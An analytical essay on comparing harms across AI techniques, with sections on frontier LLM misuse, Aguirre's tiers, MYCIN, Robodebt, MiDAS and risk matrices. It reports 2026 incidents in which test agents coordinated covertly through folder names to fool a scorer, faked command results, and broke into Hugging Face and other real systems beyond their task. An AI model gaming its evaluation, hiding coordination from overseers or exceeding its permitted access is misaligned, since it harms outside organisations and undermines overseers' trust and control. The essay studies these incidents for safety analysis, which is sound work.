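Suppose 1,000 hospitals each build their own prescription checker, and each checker has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous new drug, independently of the others. About ten hospitals will have the fault, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 30 will. If all 1,000 use the same checker, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital has the fault.

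How many people a failure affects depends mostly on how widely the system is deployed, whether it is a drug-pair table or an LLM. Rule-based government systems have wronged very large numbers of people. The technique also matters, because one LLM can do jobs that would otherwise need many separate programs, so a single fault can appear in hospitals, banks and schools in the same week. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A supplier that runs the model centrally can also correct it everywhere at once, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

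### Usefulness to someone who means harm

An attacker who wants to misuse the reactor program has to break into the plant, and could then do enormous damage. Misusing a public LLM may take only an account and some careful wording. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals already use AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail, and both criminal groups and state-associated attackers use them in cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that defenders also need in order to repair it.

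The evidence on biological weapons is less settled. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues write that it remains hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds people back.

An AI system's potential for misuse comes from its generality, which depends largely on the technique. Who can exploit that potential depends on how the system is deployed. The letter-drafting LLM is of almost no use to a criminal who can reach it only through the hospital's form, but if the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

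### Is general capability a risk of its own kind?

Safety engineers usually start by listing what could go wrong. They can finish that list for the reactor program but not for a general-purpose model, because nobody has a complete list of what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. This uncertainty is the best reason to put the most capable LLMs in a separate class.

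In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went further and stated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that its models can, without sufficient safeguards, find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems. It added that its Astra models, which it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities. Developers profit from a reputation for powerful models, so such claims deserve some suspicion, but exaggeration is less likely here because OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing failure that had delayed its own research.

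The argument does not show that LLMs are the most dangerous technique. Bengio and colleagues deliberately cover only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leave out bias and privacy, so they do not compare LLMs with rule-based systems. A small LLM that sorts doctors' notes into folders uses the same technique as a frontier model but has hardly any of these abilities.

Judgements in this area also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Six months later, OpenAI called its own incident a warning that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. OpenAI stopped its agents, so the incident does not meet that definition, but it makes the February judgement harder to rely on.

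### AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal research model that it had not planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret text called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal store that was connected to the internet.

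METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in the names of folders in the shared store. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They divided up the work of finding a way to fool the test's automatic scorer.

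On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. About 700 agents then attacked the platform, mainly to look for clues about the scorer, while others declined to join. OpenAI says the attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. METR found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

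The attack did not help the agents in the test. Most of them already had their flags, but had wrongly inferred from a published description that the scorer would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The instructions had stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

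Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. The model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually concluded in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from a comparison of three isolated cases.

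Both companies had asked their models to attack software and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI later found that adding the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same kind of test.

The cases show that an agent can have more access than its operators meant to give it. The agents at OpenAI broke through the barrier, while Anthropic had no barrier in place. An LLM that could only return text to a reader would not have broken into anything in either case. At OpenAI, severity also grew with the number of copies, because agents could build on each other's discoveries.

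### Are language agents safer than other agents?

Some researchers think the danger of advanced AI depends on an agent's design, but they disagree about which design is best. An older method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards.

The reward used to train a system may fail to capture what its designers wanted. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a robot meant to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down instead of stacking it. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. One program learned to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When it was moved to a world with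 many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents largely avoid these problems. A language agent has an LLM at its centre and stores its goals, observations and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, such agents were placed in a simulated town, and one spent a day campaigning in a local election. To get a language agent to stack bricks, a person can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the LLM supplies the common sense. An overseer can also read the agent's plans and stop any that are dangerous.

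They illustrate the benefit with an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He multiplied the probabilities of four steps, each conditional on the ones before and on the arrival of AI that matches people across the board:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large benefit | Modest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet situations that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
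| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The last two columns show how much the conclusion depends on assumptions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the reductions to express how strong they find their arguments, and did not measure them. Their two choices give final risks that differ by a factor of almost 40. The estimate also leaves out misuse. Yum objected that an agent that reliably follows instructions will also follow a malicious person's instructions. Kirk-Giannini replied that the claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI.

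### LLMs now learn from rewards too

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with reinforcement learning, but developers now combine the two. The essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* accepts that a chain of simple LLM steps is fairly easy to monitor, since each step only tries to produce a good next token. Its objection is that reinforcement learning in the core of training rewards planning ahead, after which one can no longer trust the written reasoning. According to *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do*, all leading language models are now reinforcement-learning agents that training holds close to a "base" model, which only predicts text. A standard way to do this is to maximise

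(expected reward) − β × KL

where KL measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the base model's, and β sets the price of moving. This should keep the model near things a person might plausibly have written. The penalty grows slowly, however. If the trained model always takes one particular action, KL equals the natural logarithm of 1/q, where q is the action's probability under the base model. That is 6.9 for an action with a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million, so an action a thousand times rarer costs only twice as much. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* concludes from a theoretical analysis that the penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour.

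The problem may come from the agents' task rather than their training method. *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* argues that agents run into old reinforcement-learning problems because people ask them to pursue long-term objectives through actions with delayed consequences. If so, storing the goal in plain English does not remove these problems, though decades of research on them may help.

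The Hugging Face incident is evidence on both sides. The agents were given their task in words, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend, and still pursued a high score by means nobody wanted. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training reinforced them. It says this may have contributed to the incident. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued that the LLM inside an agent would not know that its outputs drive the agent's actions. But the July agents studied their own scorer, and METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained commands whose results the agents had faked.

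The agents did write much of their reasoning in readable English, but that makes an agent safer only if a person or program reads it in time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the software was not running on these tests. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was.

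### Systems that only answer questions

Another way to limit severity is to avoid building agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and answer questions with an explicit degree of uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to speed up science. It could also estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the probability is too high.

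The proposal addresses the danger shown by the 2026 incidents, because a system that only answers questions cannot itself break into anything. It does less to prevent misuse, since people can still act on a harmful answer. A user could also write a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the next step and carries out each answer, which would make the combination an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that goal-directed behaviour might emerge unexpectedly as question-answering systems improve. They therefore prefer to invest in language agents, whose goals are at least written down, though they concede that building no agents may be safer. Neither side has tested its design at the level of capability under discussion.

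### Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, proposes a classification that doesn't mention technique. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he rates systems by autonomy (how far they act without human oversight), generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). The danger, in his view, lies where all three are strong:

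| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, with proof that people can control the system and shut it down |
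| 4 | Above a limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limit is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use, and would stand until countries agreed to lift it.

The tiers separate systems that a ranking of techniques groups together. A capable LLM that only drafts text is in tier 2 because it is strong in generality and intelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably belong in tier 3. The reactor program is strong only in autonomy, so it falls in tier 1, where any requirements depend on how it is used. A drug-pair table is in tier 0, although an error in it can kill a patient. The scheme is therefore a poor guide to everyday harm, which it leaves to other rules.

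Autonomy is hard to rate because it can change after a regulator has classified the model. A customer can turn a text-drafting LLM into an agent by connecting it to tools, and Anthropic's configuration error gave its models access that nobody intended. If a regulator rated each model by its most autonomous possible use, nearly every capable LLM would end up in tier 3.

"Strong" intelligence is just as hard to define because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. They also report that recent improvements have come increasingly from further training of finished models and from using more computing power when the models run. Aguirre's limit on operations per second addresses the use of more computing power, but developers could still make a model considerably more capable without crossing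 either limit.

The scheme also gives no separate weight to reach or misuse. A specialised biology model that is strong only in intelligence would be in tier 1, even if it would help someone design a weapon more than a tier 2 chatbot would. Under Aguirre's scheme, that risk could be covered only by the case-by-case rules for tier 1.

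## Evidence from the same task and from past harm

Aguirre's tiers, like most rankings of techniques, are based on reasoning about what systems could do. There is less evidence of how systems have actually behaved, but researchers have sometimes given competing systems the same task and counted the errors, and courts, auditors and journalists have documented harm that some systems caused in use.

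### Why the test cases should match

To compare its prescription checkers fairly, a hospital would give each the same prescriptions and patient records. Pharmacists would then judge the alerts without knowing which checker raised them, because their opinion of LLMs could otherwise affect the scores.

Testing two systems on the same cases makes a small difference between them easier to detect. Suppose a rule-based checker is wrong on 55 of 1,000 prescriptions and an LLM is wrong on 35 of the same 1,000. Both are right on 930 and both are wrong on 20, so these 950 don't help show which is better. Of the remaining 50, the rule-based checker alone is wrong on 35 and the LLM alone on 15. If the two were equally good, each of the 50 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. With a separate set of 1,000 prescriptions for each checker, the same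 error rates would be weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time.

The pharmacists would also have to record what kind of error each checker made. If most of the rules' 35 errors were needless alerts and the LLM's 15 were missed interactions that could kill, the LLM would be more dangerous despite making fewer errors.

### MYCIN and the meningitis test

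One of the most careful early tests of an expert system came close to this design. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on acute meningitis, where a doctor often has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the cause. The team's earlier test on blood infections had encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with one another about the best treatment.

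For the new test, a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. These eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

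Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions, which the researchers had put in random order and a uniform format. The raters did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They judged each prescription to be equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most raters accepted the treatment | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
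|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treating doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80, the most of any of the ten prescribers, but the best specialist received 50 out of 80. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Yu and colleagues claimed only that it compared favourably with them.

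MYCIN and the treating doctors each won majority approval in seven cases, but they made different kinds of error. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win over most raters, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many raters wanted a second drug or a different combination until the laboratory had identified the organism. The doctors tended to prescribe too many drugs. They gave two or three in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN's advice was therefore more likely to leave an infection untreated, while the doctors' treatment was more likely to cause side effects. Either could come out ahead, depending on how a score weighted these two harms.

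Yu and colleagues credited the result partly to the program's thoroughness. A doctor has to think of a rare disease to recognise it, while MYCIN checked the risk factors for every kind of meningitis in its knowledge base in every case. In the tuberculosis case, a week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue. Five of the seven treatments that missed a treatable cause were for that patient, and all five came from people. The researchers also kept MYCIN's knowledge more current than the textbooks, but this required continual upkeep, which Digital's staff found demanding with XCON.

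Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was safe. A system that misses a treatable cause in 26% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of missing none in ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). MYCIN never entered routine use, and the test used case summaries on paper, so it could not show what doctors would do with the advice or what would happen to their patients.

The study compared an expert system with people, so it does not rank AI techniques, but the same design could be used to compare them. Researchers could add an LLM as an eleventh prescriber and keep the raters blind. They would need new cases, because the LLM may have learned from published accounts of the old ones. They would also have to decide who reads the summaries, because a person had to enter each patient's details into MYCIN, whereas an LLM could read the text directly. A data-entry mistake would then count against only MYCIN.

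The benchmarks of Gardner, Cheng and their colleagues also used shared cases but didn't include handwritten rules, so none of these tests directly compared the techniques at the two ends of the usual ranking. Any result for LLMs would need a model version and a date.

### Robodebt's faulty division

The best-documented harm from simple rules comes from government offices. Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover overpaid income support. By law, a person's entitlement depends on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' figures for a whole year or period of employment. The software compared those figures with what people had declared, and the department asked them to explain any discrepancy online. If someone did not reply, left gaps or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided the total evenly over the fortnights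 of employment and calculated a debt from the result.

An invented example shows the fault. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly receives A$500 a fortnight in support. Suppose support falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer has reported A$26,000 for the full year, so the software calculates

26,000 / 26 = 1,000 per fortnight

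(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 overpaid per fortnight

450 × 13 = 5,850 in total

She owes nothing, but receives a demand for A$5,850, possibly with a 10% recovery fee. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation assigns half of her wages to months when she had no work. It would have given the right result for someone who earned exactly A$1,000 every fortnight.

Real cases were similar. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported on the scheme as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about the government. One complainant, Mr S, was a casual security guard who said he had claimed support only when he had no shifts. He confirmed the tax office's annual figure because it was correct, and the software turned it into a debt of A$3,777.43. The department reduced the debt to zero after he supplied more detail. For Mr S and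 four other complainants, reassessment cut the combined debts from A$16,211 to A$1,210. These cases came from complaints, so they are not a random sample, and Glenn noted that averaging worked in some people's favour.

The department itself had in effect run a broader same-task comparison before the scheme began. In 2014 its staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually, and the two amounts differed in just over 95% of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). This figure counts differences of any size in either direction, so it does not mean that 95% of these people owed nothing. The result was still a clear warning, as was that of a pilot in 2015. The royal commission, a public inquiry that later examined the scheme, concluded from the pilot that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce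 debts that were probably inaccurate, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The department had seldom used averaging before, and usually when the person agreed that their income had been regular. Compliance officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could demand payroll records from employers. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, 39 times as many, and left recipients to find their old payslips, although some of their former employers had closed.

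*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government later repaid A$746 million and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. It put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The royal commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

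Robodebt is a poor example of an expert system because, instead of experts' knowledge, it contained a rule that the relevant experts had advised against. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) finds that it departed from Australian guidance for "expert systems". The idea for Robodebt came from a compliance branch under pressure to do more reviews, and a government lawyer had advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law.

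### MiDAS and the missing data

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) had a different fault. The state's unemployment agency used it to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state reviewed some of these and found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, and that auditors wanted the agency to explain its accusations better to the people accused.

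Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that MiDAS, which cost $47 million, had a major fault in importing data. As a result, it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. For example, a sensible rule might flag claimants who did not report wages that their employers had reported. But if the software failed to import the claimants' own reports, it would flag people who had declared every dollar.

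The 93% applies only to fraud findings that the computer system made and the state had reviewed by then, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had examined that year, as part of a review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The press put the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more. If so, at least 37% of the 53,633 accusations were wrong.

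None of these percentages is the error rate for all the claims MiDAS handled, which is the kind of figure needed to compare it with another system that screened the same claims. If MiDAS had processed a million claims and wrongly accused 20,000 people, it would have made a false accusation in 2% of claims. That would still be a disaster for those 20,000 people.

### Did readable rules help?

Robodebt and MiDAS suggest that simple rules can do enormous harm when officials apply them to large numbers of people without checking the results. But human involvement alone would not have been enough to prevent it. In July 2015, a year before the online system started, the department behind Robodebt began a manual version of the new process, with 100,000 discrepancies to assess. When people did not respond fully, compliance officers averaged their income by hand. The rule was just as wrong when officers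 applied it themselves, and automation mainly let the department apply it far more often.

Someone who prefers rules could reply, with some justification, that people could find and prove these faults because the rules were readable. The government lawyer needed only a description of averaging to see the legal problem in 2014, two years before the online system existed. Anyone who knew the rule could also show that it would fail for people with uneven earnings. If a neural network had estimated each person's fortnightly income instead, critics might have had to collect thousands of wrong estimates to establish a pattern, though they could still have objected that an estimate does not prove what a person earned.

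The scheme's history shows how little this advantage can help in practice. Glenn examined the business rules in 2017 and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information available to the department at the time. He warned that averaging might be less accurate for people with uneven earnings and suggested testing a sizeable sample of debts. He also found that the department had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low. But he did not call for an end to averaging. According to the royal commission's report, the two departments had misled his office, and one had concealed the 2014 legal advice. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) was still reporting "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations.

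The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, five years after the lawyer's advice. BTW Media notes that the government consented to the court's orders in the case that led to this change, after accepting that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The scheme as a whole did not go to a contested trial.

The readable rule also did not make the decisions clear to the people affected. Ms D, another of the complainants, had her payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, and considered herself reasonably well educated. The department eventually cut her debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21, but she still did not understand why. Glenn found that the online system did not clearly state that it averaged income. Ms D was protected by having kept her payslips, which would have corrected a neural network's estimate just as well. The Royal Commission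 into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that governments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and consider creating a body to audit them.

In Michigan, even published rules might not have helped much, because someone reading them could have missed a fault in the imported data, like the old laboratory results that the anticoagulant checker retrieved. To find such a fault, an auditor would have had to compare a sample of accusations with the claimants' original records, and could have done the same whatever technique the system used.

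Auditors can also examine systems before a scandal draws attention to them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using against a list of basic requirements. Three met all of the requirements. The other six had problems that included poor control over how the algorithms performed, possible bias and weak protection against data leaks. The court examined the safeguards around the algorithms but did not measure how many people each one had harmed, and nine systems are too few to compare techniques. Its method still has an advantage over a collection of scandals because it also includes the systems that passed.

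### Why incident counts cannot rank techniques

Several organisations keep public lists of harm involving AI, and one could try to rank the techniques by counting the entries for each. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists Robodebt as incident 57, with 39 news reports attached, including The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017).

Such a count lacks a denominator, the number of times people used each technique. It also mixes easy jobs with dangerous ones. The figures in this table are invented:

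| | Expert systems | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk jobs | 4 incidents in 2 million uses (2 per million) | 360 in 90 million (4 per million) |
| High-risk jobs | 360 in 18 million (20 per million) | 400 in 10 million (40 per million) |
| All jobs | 364 in 20 million (18.2 per million) | 760 in 100 million (7.6 per million) |

A database would show 760 incidents for LLMs and 364 for expert systems, so LLMs would look about twice as dangerous. Per million uses, however, LLMs have fewer than half as many incidents as expert systems. But in both low-risk and high-risk work, LLMs cause incidents at twice the rate of expert systems. Their overall rate is lower only because people mostly use them for low-risk jobs. A hospital that wanted a checker for one particular job would need the rates in the first two rows, which a database could not supply.

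The way organisations assign tasks to different techniques could distort the comparison in either direction. If they generally keep machine learning away from nuclear operations, as Horowitz and colleagues advised in 2019, expert systems will do more of the dangerous work and have worse accidents, which will make the technique look less safe than it is. Elsewhere, people may give an LLM the messy cases that no set of rules could handle, which would bias the comparison against LLMs.

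Reporting is uneven as well. For any technique, the number of recorded incidents is roughly

(number of uses) × (incidents per use) × (share of incidents that someone reports)

The number of entries in an incident database depends on how much people use a technique, how often it fails and how often journalists report its failures. If LLMs have twice as many entries as expert systems, any one of these may be twice as high. A chatbot's strange answer is easy to photograph and share, whereas nobody may notice a drug interaction that a table fails to flag. Companies can also change the count by looking harder for incidents, as Anthropic did when it searched its own test records.

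An entry in the database can represent almost any amount of harm. Robodebt, which affected more than 400,000 people, is one incident, and a chatbot insulting one customer could be another. Counting victims instead would help, but those counts can be uncertain. Official figures for Robodebt range from about 433,000 to more than 500,000, even after a Senate inquiry and a royal commission, and most incidents get far less scrutiny.

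The technique is often unclear. The database's title for Robodebt refers to an "Automated Debt Assessment System", which could describe a handwritten formula or a neural network. Robodebt's central step was a division, so including it stretches the definition of AI. If a division counts, so do millions of payroll and tax programs that work correctly every day, which would add an enormous number of harmless uses to the record of expert systems. Excluding Robodebt would remove their most notorious failure. The choice of definition can therefore move expert systems a long way up or down the ranking without any new evidence about safety.

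A popular argument in the opposite direction has a similar gap, because it compares total harm rather than harm per use. Arkoudas's *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* argues that errors in conventional software have done far more damage than AI has. This is plausible as a claim about total harm up to the time of the essay, and it is a fair answer to people who worry only about AI. But conventional software runs in nearly every bank, hospital and car, so it could cause far more harm in total while being much safer per use. The comparison is therefore little help in deciding whether a hospital should replace its drug-pair table with an LLM.

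Some records do have a denominator, such as Waymo's mileage or Anthropic's count of its test runs. A comparable record for prescription checkers would list every prescription each checker processed, along with the checker's technique and version and the kind of ward. It would also include every harm found in a later review of patients' notes, whether or not the checker had raised an alert. A hospital could start such a record with its own software. In the meantime, incident databases are useful for finding hazards to test for. After reading about MiDAS, for example, a hospital might delete part of a patient's record and see whether its checker flags the gap.

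## Combining several criteria into one order

Even a hospital with a complete record of its checkers' errors would have to decide how to combine the results, because one checker might miss fewer dangerous prescriptions while another raises fewer false alarms.

### When one technique is better on every criterion

Technique A dominates technique B if A is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the criteria has to rank A above B, however they weight them. If we treat their similar error rates on the Florida data as equal, the three CORELS rules dominate COMPAS, because the rules are easier to read and need far fewer inputs.

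Dominance becomes rarer as people add criteria. Suppose each criterion is equally likely to favour either of two techniques, independently of the others. With n criteria, the probability that the same technique wins on all of them is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

If two techniques are equally likely to win on each criterion, and the criteria are independent, the chance that one dominates the other by winning on all of them is 1/2 for two criteria but only 1/16 for five. Real criteria often go together (a short rule list is easier both to read and to verify), so dominance is probably more common than this suggests. But neither an expert system nor an LLM dominates the other if the criteria include both auditability and reading doctors' notes, because the expert system is better on the first and the LLM on the second. The criteria therefore give only a partial order, and a complete ranking requires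 someone to decide how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another.

### Why adding up grades misleads

A common shortcut is to grade each technique from 1 to 4 on every criterion, with higher grades better, and add the grades, but the resulting order can depend on which numbers are used. The grades are ordinal, so they indicate which technique is better on a criterion but not by how much. Suppose technique X gets 1 for auditability and 4 for catching dangerous prescriptions, while technique Y gets 3 for both. Y wins by 6 to 5. If the top grade were 9 instead of 4, the order of the grades would be the same, but X would win by 10 to 6.

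Turning the ICO's interpretability grades into numbers would raise this problem, because nobody has established whether the step from "very low" to "low" is as large as the step from "good" to "high". In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to averaging scores when one criterion is ordinal, using interpretability as their example.

Risk matrices, which are tables that assign a rating such as "medium" to each combination of frequency and severity categories, have a related fault. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

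For example, suppose a matrix measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and calls anything above 0.5 "high". It rates a hazard as low if both values are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, milder error | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Rare, worse error | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

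The matrix gives the higher rating to the error with less than half the risk. In both rows, probability and severity add up to 0.75. Whenever two hazards have that sum and one is rated low and the other medium, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order, so choosing at random would do better. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of hazards in which the more frequent ones tend to be less severe. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which the categories of a US military standard reverse the order of two fuel leaks.

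Cox also found that different users can give the same risks opposite ratings, because they have to judge the categories subjectively. He recommended using matrices with caution, and they can still help a group discuss its hazards. But a chart that labels expert systems "low risk" and LLMs "high risk" may have the same faults, and readers can't check this unless they see the probabilities and severities behind the labels.

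### Choosing weights

Measured quantities, such as misses per thousand prescriptions, are better than grades, but combining them still requires weights. A common method gives the worst option on each criterion 0 points and the best 100, and then calculates

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

where each v is an option's score on one criterion and the weights w add up to 1.

People often choose the weights by how important each criterion sounds. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, calls this invalid and gives safety as an example of a criterion that may get too much weight. It recommends swing weighting, which bases each weight on how much it matters to go from the worst option to the best on that criterion. A family may care most about safety in a car, but if all the cars it is considering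 are about equally safe, safety should have little effect on the choice. Similarly, auditability should get almost no weight when a hospital chooses between two short drug-pair tables, but may get a lot when it compares a table with an LLM.

Small changes in the weights can change the winner. In an example from the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), the options have these scores:

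| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total with weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15% | Total with weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 32.5 | 27 |

Options A and C change places, but no choice of weights could put B above A, because A dominates B.

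A weighted sum also lets a very good score on one criterion offset a terrible score on another. An easily audited checker could rank first even if it missed half of all dangerous prescriptions. A hospital can prevent this by setting minimum standards first and comparing only the checkers that meet them.

### Letting each criterion vote

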